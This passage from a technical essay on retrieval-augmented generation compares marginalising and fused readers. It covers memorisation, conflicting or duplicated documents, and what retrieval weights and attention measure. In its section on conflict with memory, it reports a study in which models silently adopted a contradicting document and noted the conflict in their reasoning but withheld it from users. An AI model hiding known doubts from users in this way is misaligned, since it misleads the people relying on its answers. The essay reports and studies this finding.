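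Better retrieval is another possible cause. FiD's ratio fell from 14.1% to 4.8% as its recall rose from 48.5% to 72.9%. A straight line between these points gives a ratio of about 9% at RAG's recall of 62.5%, so retrieval would explain about four of the 10.5 points between the two systems. This estimate could be far off, because the number of passages also changed between the two FiD versions.

The readers also differed: FiD used T5, and RAG used BART, a smaller model. Size alone probably doesn't explain FiD's lower ratio, since Longpre and colleagues found more memorisation in larger models. But T5 and BART were also trained on different text in different ways, and Chen and colleagues didn't test either model with both methods.

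Each system also had its own set of test questions, because the filter kept only the questions that system had answered correctly. RAG's set could therefore contain more questions with familiar answers than FiD's. With 100 passages, FiD's ratio was 4.1% for familiar answers and 0.5% for unfamiliar ones, and 86% of its questions had familiar answers. For FiD, a set with only familiar answers would raise the overall ratio only slightly, from 3.6% to 4.1%.

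The dataset mattered more. On TriviaQA, FiD with five passages had a ratio of 16.9%, higher than RAG's 15.3% on Natural Questions. Chen and colleagues didn't run RAG on TriviaQA, so they compared the two methods on only one dataset.

### Answers that appear in no passage

Chen and colleagues also counted how often each system gave an answer that none of its unedited passages contained. On Natural Questions, this happened for 20.2% of RAG's answers and 3.4% of FiD's. But RAG had five passages per question and FiD had 100, so FiD's passages were far more likely to contain any given answer, including a wrong one.

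| | Passages contain the correct answer | Share of questions | Answers found in no passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, 5 passages | Yes | 63% | 7.0% |
| RAG, 5 passages | No | 37% | 42.1% |
| FiD, 100 passages | Yes | 89% | 1.7% |
| FiD, 100 passages | No | 11% | 17.1% |

If retrieval had succeeded as often for RAG as for FiD, and RAG had otherwise behaved the same, about 11% of RAG's answers would have been absent from the passages (0.89 × 7.0% + 0.11 × 42.1%). Retrieval therefore accounts for a little over half the gap. The extra text available to FiD could account for some of the rest.

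Of these answers, only 9.6% of RAG's and 12.4% of FiD's were correct by exact match. They may not have come from memory, though. Chen and colleagues found that most differed from the answers of a T5 model trained on the same questions without documents, and suggest that the passages influenced the readers even when the exact answer was missing. This inference is reasonable for FiD, which is also based on T5, but weaker for RAG, which is based on BART, because BART's memory may differ from T5's.

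### Edits that withdraw the answer

A low memorisation ratio shows that a reader takes names and dates from its passages, but not that it understands what the passages say about them. To test that understanding, Chen and colleagues kept the answer in the passage and changed the verb around it. For example, one question asked when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, and the original passage said that the 1995 Bills won the AFC East.

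The table shows how often FiD, with 100 passages, still gave the original answer after the edits had changed every sentence that contained it.

| Edit | Example | Still gave the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The 1995 Bills did not win | 71.3% |
| Modal verb | The 1995 Bills might win | 84.1% |
| Future tense | The 1995 Bills will win | 86.9% |
| New verb chosen by a language model | The 1995 Bills lost | 84.7% |

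The same model gave the old answer only 2.4% of the time when another entity had replaced it. Together, the two results suggest that FiD was mostly copying an entity of the right type from a relevant passage, largely regardless of what the sentence asserted. The answer "1995" depends on the passage in a narrow sense, because replacing the date would probably change the answer, but a passage saying that the team did not win doesn't support it.

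The test is somewhat harsh on FiD, which was trained to give a short answer to every question, not to decline. If a passage says that the 1995 Bills "might win", 1995 may still be the best available guess. The figures also cover a small part of the data, since with 100 passages the edits reached every relevant sentence in only about 12–16% of the questions that FiD had answered correctly. Chen and colleagues didn't run these edits on RAG, so the results don't show whether marginalising would have done any better.

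### Later tests with the same model and documents

A fairer comparison would use the same model and documents for both methods. Corallo and Papotti (2026) come close to this in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They compared a per-document method with a concatenated prompt, keeping the language model, prompts and retrieved documents fixed. One version of the per-document method did better in 11 of 16 settings. But they scored whether answers were correct, not whether the documents supported them. Their method also isn't strictly marginalising, because it picks each token from the document that gives it the highest adjusted score.

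*Grounded Decoding* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) measures support, including citation quality, with the passages and prompts held fixed. However, every method it compares starts from a prompt that contains all the documents, so the experiment tests ways of making a fused reader more faithful. Applying Chen and colleagues' edits to Corallo and Papotti's set-up, with a weighted sum in place of the highest score, would compare marginalising with fusing much more directly.

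## What each method does when documents disagree

When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in every passage, the passages still agreed with one another, but real search results often conflict. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, cite a study in which 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google returned conflicting evidence. They distinguish conflict between documents from conflict between a document and a model's parametric memory. Both kinds can arise in a fused reader, but only the second can arise in a marginalising reader, because it processes one document at a time.

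### One disagreement under both formulas

Suppose someone asks who designed a town's library. Document A has a weight of 0.6 and gives the architect as Ada Byrne. Document B has a weight of 0.4 and gives the architect as Carl Dorn. Treat each name as two tokens, with these probabilities from the reader:

| Token | With document A | With document B |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada" first | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "Carl" first | 0.05 | 0.90 |
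| "Byrne" after "Ada" | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| "Dorn" after "Ada" | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| "Dorn" after "Carl" | 0.10 | 0.95 |

For "Ada Dorn", a person who appears in neither document, the two formulas give

$$p_{\text{Seq}}=0.6\times0.9\times0.01+0.4\times0.05\times0.5\approx0.015$$

$$p_{\text{Tok}}=(0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.05)\times(0.6\times0.01+0.4\times0.5)\approx0.115$$

The same steps give the other two names:

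| Answer | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Byrne | 0.515 | 0.342 |
| Carl Dorn | 0.345 | 0.172 |
| Ada Dorn (invented) | 0.015 | 0.115 |

Both versions rank Ada Byrne first, but RAG-Token gives the invented name, Ada Dorn, over seven times as much probability. After "Ada", RAG-Sequence has moved 96% of the weight to document A, so B's surname gets little probability, whereas RAG-Token leaves B with 40% of the weight. A system that picks the most probable answer would still output Ada Byrne, but one that samples each token from RAG-Token's probabilities would output Ada Dorn about one time in nine.

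RAG-Sequence avoids the invented name, but a user who sees only its top answer doesn't learn that Carl Dorn had a probability of 0.345. The separate terms also show that each document strongly supports a different answer, since document A alone gives Ada Byrne 0.855 and document B alone gives Carl Dorn 0.855. If both documents were vague and each gave Ada Byrne 0.515 and Carl Dorn 0.345, the averages would be the same. A marginalising system could use the separate terms to tell these cases apart and warn the user that the documents conflict, but standard decoding discards the terms after adding them up.

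### Copies of one source

If the retriever also returns document C, a reprint of document B with the same score, the rescaled weights are 0.43 for A and 0.29 each for B and C. RAG-Sequence then gives Carl Dorn 0.49 and Ada Byrne 0.37, so its answer changes even though document C adds no new evidence.

The formula assumes that exactly one document is correct and gives each candidate its own share of the prior. A document and its copy should arguably split one share, but the softmax gives each a full share. The retriever makes this double counting more likely because it gives nearly identical texts nearly identical scores, so they tend to reach the top k together.

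Copies are common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of these copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out many articles' near-copies.

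Fused readers can also treat copies as confirmation. Metales and colleagues gave four language models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when the prompt contained one report, and 71% when it contained three identical reports from different outlets. The larger phi4 went from 21% to 90%. With ten copies, the rates were only 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4, so acceptance did not simply rise with the number of copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% with one report to 76% with three could be due to chance. When a note stated that the reports were reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, while Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly changed.

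Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of repeating text separately from the effect of adding sources. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a detail of a fictional person, building or organisation, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The models generally preferred a government source to a social media user. Repeating the same user's table reversed that preference, shifting it by about 30 percentage points on average. Naming two users above a single copy of the table shifted the preference by only about 6 points.

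Marginalising counts copies of a report as extra evidence because of its formula, and many fused readers do the same because of how they respond to repeated text. Unlike a marginalising reader, a fused reader can use evidence that the reports share a source, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

Removing copies before the reader gets the documents would help either method. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of real articles and kept one report from each group of copies. With the other copies removed, phi4 accepted 9% of the copied false claims, down from between 57% and 67%, but the models also accepted slightly fewer true claims. A check for similar text works only on near-verbatim copies. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the versions that three language models had reworded.

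### What a fused reader can do

Suppose document B is the newspaper's correction, published a week after document A, and states that the first report named the wrong architect. RAG-Sequence still outputs Ada Byrne, because A has the higher weight. It would output Carl Dorn only if the retriever gave the correction more weight. A fused reader could compare the dates, connect the correction to the earlier report and answer "Carl Dorn". If neither document settled the matter, it could report both names and their sources.

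Training on single reference answers gives the reader little reason to learn to report a disagreement. Suppose that, when documents conflict in the training questions, the reference matches the higher-ranked document 60% of the time and the other document 40% of the time. If the reader can't tell these cases apart, it minimises its loss by giving the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Any probability given to "the sources disagree" raises the loss, because that sentence is never the reference. Choosing between systems by exact match also discourages reporting the disagreement, because such an answer never matches the reference.

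Comparing dates would lower the training loss if the reference answer usually agreed with the newer document. But the early readers were trained on passages from a single snapshot of Wikipedia, which probably contained few pairs of an old report and its correction. So although a fused reader's design lets it compare documents, it needs other training or instructions in the prompt to report disagreements regularly.

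### Changing the answer in some passages

Chen and colleagues also tested their substitutions on mixed evidence, using the FiD reader trained on 100 passages. On average, 16.7 of the 100 passages for a Natural Questions question mentioned the answer, and the researchers changed it in a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of those passages.

When half the passages were changed at random to support a new answer, FiD gave the original answer 52% of the time and the new one 25% of the time. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. Since the passages were evenly split between the two answers, Chen and colleagues conclude that FiD used its parametric memory to choose between them.

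The substitutes may also have been too implausible to compete. One follow-up test reduced both problems by using 97 questions whose answers never occurred in the training data, with substitutes that were valid answers to another reading of each question. FiD gave the original answer for 39 questions and the substitute for 33. The small gap fits either explanation, and with so few questions it could be due to chance.

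The passages also had unequal influence. Changing the answer in a random quarter of the passages that mentioned it switched FiD to the new answer in 8% of cases, while changing it in the quarter with the highest retrieval or attention scores did so in about 30%. When Chen and colleagues left only the three passages with the highest attention scores unchanged, FiD still gave the original answer 69% of the time and the new one 12%. A few prominent passages can outweigh many others, which would limit the effect of copies far down the list but increase the effect of a false passage near the top.

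FiD's confidence was a poor indicator of whether the passages conflicted. On Natural Questions, the probability it gave its answer fell in 48% of cases when a quarter of the passages were changed, 50% when half were changed and 52% when all were changed. A score unrelated to the edits would also fall about half the time. On TriviaQA, the probability fell somewhat more often, rising from 62% to 74% of cases as more passages were changed. The score is probably FiD's confidence in whichever answer it gave. Chen and colleagues describe it as confidence in the correct answer, but FiD almost never gave that answer when every passage was changed.

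They then trained separate models, called calibrators, to decide when FiD should abstain. Each test question came in two versions, one with the original passages, which FiD should answer, and one with conflicting passages, where it should abstain. The conflicts came from random substitutes, from other readings of an ambiguous question, or from Wikipedia pages of different dates.

| Conflicts in the calibrator's training | Accuracy on random substitutes | Accuracy on other readings | Accuracy on different dates |
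|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Random substitutes | 98.6% | 13.6% | 28.6% |
| Other readings | 42.2% | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| Different dates | 37.2% | 40.4% | 92.9% |
| All three | 98.2% | 54.5% | 72.6% |

Scores as low as 4.5% suggest that a question counted as correct only if the calibrator was right about both versions, because a calibrator that always let FiD answer would be right on half of the versions. Each calibrator did well on the kind of conflict it had trained on, but the one trained on random substitutes was nearly useless on realistic conflicts. It had probably learned to detect names that looked out of place. Training on other readings of a question transferred better, although the test with different dates used only 55 questions.

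Chen and colleagues ran all of these mixed-evidence tests on FiD alone, so there is no matching result for marginalising. The formula suggests that its confidence would behave differently. If the reader gave Ada Byrne a probability of 0.855 with either document A or document B, RAG-Sequence would also give her 0.855, compared with 0.515 when the documents disagree. The probability should fall whenever documents with substantial weight support different answers, but only if the reader follows each document. If it answered Ada Byrne from memory even with document B, the average would stay high despite the conflict.

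### Conflict with the reader's memory

*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) studied only conflicts between a document and a model's memory. The researchers gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, a single document that contradicted something the models knew. They chose 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and for each question generated a document that argued for a plausible wrong answer. They also used two existing sets of conflicts.

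In the multiple-choice version, the models usually adopted the document's answer on every set except one whose claims were openly counterfactual. Only about a third of the responses told the user about the conflict. Most often, a model adopted the document's answer and flagged nothing, which Luo and colleagues call silent adoption. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user. In realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

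An answer can be fully faithful, because the document supports it and the model relied on that document, even if the model had reason to doubt it and didn't tell the user. Marginalising and fusing are the same when there is only one document, so the experiment can't favour either. It does suggest that a model reading each document separately will often accept a false passage without signalling any doubt, which leaves the weighted sum as the only safeguard.

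Making a model favour documents over its memory can also increase errors. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the errors made when documents contradicted what the models had learned. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts, a decoding method that favours the documents cut errors from relying too heavily on memory from 13.6% to 7.3%. But errors from taking the wrong information from the documents rose from 5.2% to 14.3%, so total errors increased.

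### Real disagreements in search results

Swapped names imitate only one kind of disagreement between documents, misinformation. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 queries with about nine Google results each. Two trained annotators independently labelled each query's results and settled their differences, and a third checked the outcome. Only five of the 297 queries with some conflict involved misinformation. The queries came from collections likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions don't describe searches in general.

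Cattan and colleagues defined a suitable response for each type. The model should answer directly if the results agree, and combine different but compatible answers without presenting them as a debate. If the results contain conflicting opinions or research findings, it should summarise the sides neutrally. It should prefer newer figures to outdated ones and ignore misinformation.

The tests covered six model set-ups, all with the retrieved results concatenated in one prompt. A language model judged whether each response fitted its type, and it agreed with human judges on 89 of the 100 responses they checked. With an ordinary prompt, between 59% and 68% of responses fitted their type. The table shows the best of the six, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on.

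| Type | Queries | Ordinary prompt | Model first predicts the type | Model is told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Compatible answers | 115 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 67 | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With the ordinary prompt, search results supported 96.2% of this model's factual sentences, but it described conflicting opinions suitably only 36.2% of the time. It typically gave one side, or gave both with a strong bias. A faithfulness score based only on support would barely reflect this problem.

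Asking the model to name the type of conflict before answering doubled its score on conflicting opinions, which suggests that it could already report a disagreement but rarely did so unprompted. The extra step slightly lowered its score when there was no conflict, perhaps because the model sometimes predicted one anyway. The best model named the type correctly for only 65.3% of queries. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) makes a similar comparison by running its benchmark questions with and without a sentence that asks the model to point out conflicting answers.

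Cattan and colleagues didn't test marginalising. In 230 of their 458 queries, the documents give compatible answers or conflicting opinions, and a system that outputs only its most probable short answer couldn't respond suitably to these. It would need an extra step to turn the separate predictions into a report.

### One agent per document

MADAM-RAG (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, 2025) adds such a step. It gives each document to a separate copy of a language model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone. Another call to the model, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. Each agent then reads the aggregator's text and can defend or revise its own answer. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

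The agents' first answers resemble the separate predictions in marginalising. The aggregator then reads these answers together instead of taking a weighted sum, so it can report two answers rather than choosing one. Asked when Michael Jordan was born, for example, it can keep 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor while rejecting 1998, which comes from a false document.

Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions with an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each. Some documents contain a swapped name, some are irrelevant, and some valid answers have more supporting documents than others. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. They also used FaithEval, where false documents contradict the one correct answer, and AmbigDocs, where different people or things share a name.

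| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Concatenated prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Concatenated prompt | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Concatenated prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

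MADAM-RAG did better in all nine comparisons, though its lead on RAMDocs with Llama was only nine questions. Most of Llama's 15.8-point gain on FaithEval came before any debate. Llama scored 37.8% after one round of separate answers and aggregation, and further rounds added 5.3 points. With five or six documents, three rounds take about 20 calls to the model, compared with one for a concatenated prompt.

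Reading documents separately, as MADAM-RAG does, helped when one valid answer had more support than another. Wang and colleagues kept one answer at a single supporting document and increased the other's from one to three. Accuracy with the concatenated prompt fell by up to 8%, probably because the model increasingly left out the answer with less support, while MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell less. Both methods did poorly with repeated falsehoods. As the number of false documents rose from one to three, accuracy with the concatenated prompt fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but remained higher.

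A simpler method comes closer to marginalising. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *To Isolate or to Score?*, had models of seven to nine billion parameters answer from each document separately, then took a vote. With random documents and equal votes, this is like RAG-Sequence with equal weights, except that each document backs only one answer instead of spreading its probability over several. On questions whose documents contradicted each other because names had been swapped, voting raised Llama 3.1 8B from 13.9% with a concatenated prompt to 50.6%, and Mistral 7B from 18.1% to 24.5%. Weighting the votes by judged document quality raised Mistral to 43.5% but didn't help Llama. Qwen3 8B fell from 60.8% to 58.6% with the weighted vote.

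Lee, Park and Lim conclude that reading documents separately helps models that handle several at once poorly, and does little for other models. Llama's results support this but may exaggerate the benefit. Llama scored only 29.8% on TriviaQA with a concatenated prompt, while Mistral scored 67.6%, so Llama may have had a specific problem with that prompt. Voting also returns a single answer, so it can't show that the documents disagree.

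Artificial conflicts may also favour separate reading because answers are easier to extract from templated text. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) tests a system that extracts an answer from each document and groups matching answers, using conflicts between Chinese and English documents. The system beat single-call models on documents built from templates, but a set of simple rules got a perfect score on the same documents. On more natural wording, it did worse than the single-call models because it often failed to extract the right answer from a document. Extraction errors are hard to repair because the later steps have only the extracted answers.

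Much of the benefit of examining documents separately may come from choosing which ones to fuse. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) had a model score each document's relevance and then put the best ones into a single prompt. On 237 CONFLICTS questions with one correct answer, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 56.1% to 63.7% when the prompt had room for only three documents. Also assessing consistency and conflict raised accuracy to 65.8%, but that extra gain could be due to chance, and the same additions slightly lowered accuracy on RAMDocs. Sampling three answers from the original prompt and taking a vote didn't help. The test measured only whether the model found the right answer, and left out questions where a good response has to present more than one.

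## What the probability attached to each document means

In the library example, RAG-Sequence answered "Ada Byrne" largely because document A had a weight of 0.6 and document B had 0.4. A user might take such a weight to measure the document's relevance, its reliability or its contribution to the answer. A document is relevant if it contains information that helps to answer the question, and reliable if its statements are true. It contributes to an answer if removing it would change the answer or the answer's probability.

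A document's relevance, its reliability and its contribution to the answer can occur in any combination. A hoax page that names the wrong architect is relevant but unreliable, and it contributes a great deal if the reader copies the name. An accurate page contributes nothing if the reader would have given the same name from memory.

*Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) separates relevance from usefulness, which it defines as the relative change in answer quality when the prompt includes the retrieved text. Usefulness differs from contribution because it depends on whether the text makes the answer better or worse. If the hoax page turns a right answer into a wrong one, it contributes a lot but has negative usefulness.

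The faithfulness of an answer depends on how much each document contributed to it, and the choice between documents A and B depends on how reliable each one is. The document prior, the document posterior and FiD's attention capture the three properties to very different degrees.

### How retrieval scores become weights

The retriever gives document j a score, s_j, for how similar its vector is to the question's. The prior is a softmax over the k retrieved documents:

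$$p(z_j\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{s_i}}$$

The prior therefore starts out as a measure of relevance, but only relative to the other retrieved documents. Adding the same number to every score leaves the prior unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. Documents that score 80, 79 and 78 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do three much worse documents that score 60, 59 and 58. The prior therefore cannot be used to tell when none of the documents is relevant.

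The weights also depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing the first three scores by ten keeps the ranking but changes the weights to 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Training can adjust the scale, since a longer question vector widens every gap between scores, but a similarity score has no natural scale.

In one experiment, Lewis and colleagues used weights that were only loosely related to probabilities. They replaced RAG's retriever with BM25 and treated its word-matching scores as log-probabilities, so a passage that scored 15 got 20 times the weight of one that scored 12. On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence did much worse with BM25 than with an untuned DPR retriever. But on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, BM25 did slightly better than the tuned retriever (75.1% against 74.5% with three possible verdicts). Lewis and colleagues suggest that word matching suits FEVER because its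 claims centre on names. The weights may also matter less when most of the passages lead to the same verdict.

RAG's top document for these claims usually came from an article with marked evidence. This is reasonable evidence that the prior tracks relevance, but the check compared only article titles, so the retrieved 100-word passage could come from a different part of the article than the evidence. The check also tested only the ranking, so the result would be the same whether the top document had a weight of 0.3 or 0.9.

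### What training does to the weights

To see what the weights come to mean, write p_j for document j's prior and r_j for the probability that the reader gives the reference answer with that document. The marginal probability of the answer is the sum of p_i r_i over the documents. Raising one score, s_j, raises p_j and lowers the other priors:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j}=p_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j]-p_j)$$

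The bracketed 1 equals one when i and j are the same document and zero otherwise. The derivative of the log-probability of the answer is then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial s_j}=\frac{1}{p(y\mid x)}\sum_i r_i\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j}=\frac{p_j r_j-p_j\,p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}=p(z_j\mid x,y)-p(z_j\mid x)$$

The last step follows from Bayes' rule, since p_j r_j divided by p(y | x) is the posterior. Guu and colleagues derive the same result for REALM, and EMDR² also uses it to update its retriever. A document's score rises only if the reader predicts the answer better with that document than on average.

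Suppose someone asks when Tower Bridge opened, and the reference answer is "1894":

| Document | Prior | Probability of "1894" | Posterior | Posterior minus prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor guide with no date | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.24 |
| History of the bridge | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.63 | +0.33 |
| Page about London Bridge | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.09 |

The update raises the history's probability and lowers that of the other two documents. Guu and colleagues show that if the model gives the answer a probability of 1 with one document and 0 with each of the others, the update is identical to training on a label that marks the right document.

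The updates in the last column always add up to zero, so training can move weight from one document to another, but it gives the retriever no signal that a whole set is poor.

Training also shifts the weights towards documents that help predict the reference answer, which aren't always the most relevant ones. In *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) criticise training retrievers on any passage that contains the answer. Their example is a question about where Ada Lovelace was born and a sentence stating that she died in London in 1852. The gradient can produce the same error, because it raises the sentence's score if the sentence leads the reader to output "London", even though it doesn't say where she was born.

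The probability reflects a document's reliability only indirectly. If the reference answers are true, training lowers the probability of documents that lead the reader to false answers. But RAG's passages all came from Wikipedia, so its retriever had little opportunity to learn that some sources are more trustworthy than others.

Training the retriever improves RAG-Sequence's results on Natural Questions, but it changes both which documents the system retrieves and how much weight each one gets. Lewis and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

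### When the reader ignores the documents

The retriever's gradient is zero when the reader ignores the documents. Guu and colleagues describe how this can create a vicious cycle in which an untrained retriever returns unrelated documents, the reader learns to ignore them, and the retriever then cannot improve.

Guu and colleagues' main precaution was to train the retriever on a simpler matching task first. They also chose training examples for which documents were likely to help, because REALM learns by filling in missing words, and many words, such as "the", need no outside knowledge. When they hid names and dates, the top five documents contained the answer to 38.5% of the Natural Questions development set before any training on questions, compared with 24.2% when they hid random words.

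The retrieval collapse that Lewis and colleagues saw in story writing was an extreme case of this cycle. They suggest it may have happened because stories need facts less and because long outputs give the retriever a less informative gradient. Many words in a long story are equally predictable with any document, so they don't help the retriever learn which document to prefer.

A milder version appeared on MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions, some of which Wikipedia can't answer. For questions less likely to benefit from retrieval, the model learned to retrieve the same set of documents every time. Lewis and colleagues suggest from this that RAG may not need a null document, since these documents serve the same purpose. However, a high weight on one of them would mislead a user, because here it indicates that the retriever found nothing useful.

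An explicit null document avoids this confusion. Retrieval utility compares each document with the null document and, unlike the prior, can be negative for every document at once. In REALM, retrieval utility rose steadily during pre-training and predicted later question-answering accuracy better than the model's overall log-likelihood did.

### What the posterior adds

The posterior takes the answer into account, so it comes closer to measuring how much each document contributed. When RAG-Token generated a *Jeopardy!* clue about Hemingway, the posterior shifted between two documents as each novel's title began, then flattened out. Lewis and colleagues attributed the flattening to the model's memory, and supported this by showing that BART could complete the titles without documents.

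The extra check was necessary because a flat posterior doesn't by itself show that the model used memory. Suppose the reader gives an answer a probability of 0.9 with each of five documents. If all five state the answer and the probability without them is 0.1, the answer depends on the documents. If the probability without them is also 0.9, it doesn't. The posterior is the same in both cases, but retrieval utility is about 2.2 for every document in the first and zero in the second.

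A high posterior also doesn't indicate that a document is reliable. In the library example, the document that agrees with the system's answer gets almost all the weight, whichever answer the system gives. Document A's posterior is 0.996 after the system answers "Ada Byrne", but if the system had answered "Carl Dorn", document B's would have been 0.99.

The posterior is also only as reliable as the reader's probabilities. In *When to Read Documents or QA History*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2023) found that a FiD reader's confidence rose steadily during training for wrong answers as well as right ones, and that the gap between them narrowed. One cause they propose is that training raises the probability of the reference answer whether or not the passages contain it.

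A marginalising reader may have the same problem, since it trains on each document separately and many of them lack the answer. Suppose two documents have equal priors, and the reader assigns the answer a probability of 0.9 given the useful document and 0.3 given the other. The useful document's posterior is 0.75. If further training raises these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.80, its posterior falls to 0.55, although the documents haven't changed.

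A probability is calibrated if events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, found that adjusting the confidence of the retriever and reader jointly worked significantly better than adjusting the reader's alone. This suggests that retrieval scores contain information about whether an answer is right that the reader's probability lacks. But that study tested confidence in answers, whereas a test of document weights would check whether documents with a weight of 0.7 support the answer 70% of the time.

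### Attention as a document weight

FiD has no document prior, but its attention can serve as an implicit one. Izacard and Grave take the decoder's attention scores before the softmax turns them into weights. They score a passage by averaging these over its tokens and over all layers and attention heads (parallel attention calculations within a layer). They use only the scores for the first token of the answer, which worked slightly better than averaging over the whole answer.

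They tested this measure by removing passages. With 100 passages from DPR, their reader's exact match on Natural Questions was 48.2. Keeping only DPR's top ten lowered it to 42.9, but keeping the ten with the highest attention scores lowered it only to 46.8. Attention was therefore much better than the retriever at identifying passages that the reader could use. The edits by Chen and colleagues in the previous section support this, since changing the passages with the highest attention scores switched FiD's answer far more often than changing random ones.

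Izacard and Grave then trained a retriever to reproduce the attention scores. This method produced the gains of several points reported earlier for FiD. It worked even when they started from BERT without any retrieval training, whose top 20 passages contained the answer for only 4.8% of Natural Questions. Three rounds of training raised this to 67.8%. Before each round, they restarted the reader from the original T5, which they found important early on. This may have helped to break the vicious cycle, because the restarted reader had not already learned to ignore bad passages.

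The reference answer affects this signal only through the reader's earlier training, because the decoder computes its attention for the first token before it has any of the answer. If the reader attends to a passage with a plausible wrong answer, the retriever learns to prefer that passage. In marginalising, the gradient would lower the passage's weight because the passage makes the reference answer less likely.

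*Scaling Down, LiTting Up* (2023) ranks passages directly by FiD's attention scores, without training a retriever on them. *Unveiling the Magic* (2024) adapts the training method to decoder-only models, where the scores come from the answer's attention to the prompt.

Attention is not a fixed measure of relevance, however, because it depends on how the reader was trained. Akimoto and colleagues measured how much attention their FiD readers, trained with one, two or three relevant passages in ten, gave to the relevant passages in test sets where three in ten were relevant. An even spread would give these passages 30%. The table shows the ninth of the decoder's twelve layers, with the exact match of readers trained in the same way:

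| Relevant passages in training | Attention to relevant passages | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 56.3% | 88.6 |
| 2 in 10 | 51.9% | 92.2 |
| 3 in 10 | 47.4% | 93.0 |

The reader that gave the least attention to relevant passages was the most accurate. One possible reason is that a reader trained to find a single good passage concentrates on one of the three and makes less use of the others. Akimoto and colleagues improved accuracy by making attention more or less selective without retraining the reader, so attention does affect the answers. But a reader that gives a passage a larger share of its attention doesn't necessarily make better use of it.

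Another reason for caution is that the decoder multiplies each attention weight by a vector, so a large weight contributes little if its vector barely affects the output. Each passage's vectors also include a copy of the question, so some of the attention may go to the question instead of the passage.

### Training with the answer in hand

When many answers would be acceptable, the usual gradient gives the retriever a weak signal. *Hindsight* (Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues, 2021) studied this in Wizard of Wikipedia, where several passages may suit a conversation but the recorded reply draws on only one. Marginalising trains the reader on whatever the retriever returns. When that often leaves out the passage behind the reply, the reader learns to ignore the passages it is given, because they don't contain what it has to produce.

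Their solution is a second retriever, the guide, which searches with both the conversation and the reference reply. It estimates the posterior directly, across the whole collection instead of only the top k. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the reply:

$$\log p(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p_\eta(z\mid x)\big)$$

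Here Q is the guide's distribution over passages. The first term trains the reader on passages that the guide selects. The second term measures how far the ordinary retriever's distribution is from the guide's, and trains the retriever to find the same passages without access to the reply.

The guide had the right passage in its top ten 88.4% of the time. The ordinary retriever did so 63.9% of the time with the guide's help, compared with 52.8% with marginalising. Paranjape and colleagues also measured how many of the reply's words came from the retrieved passage, leaving out common words and words already in the conversation. The F1 score for the top passage rose from 17.5 to 20.8. For MS MARCO questions, which usually have one right answer, it rose only from 25.4 to 26.5.

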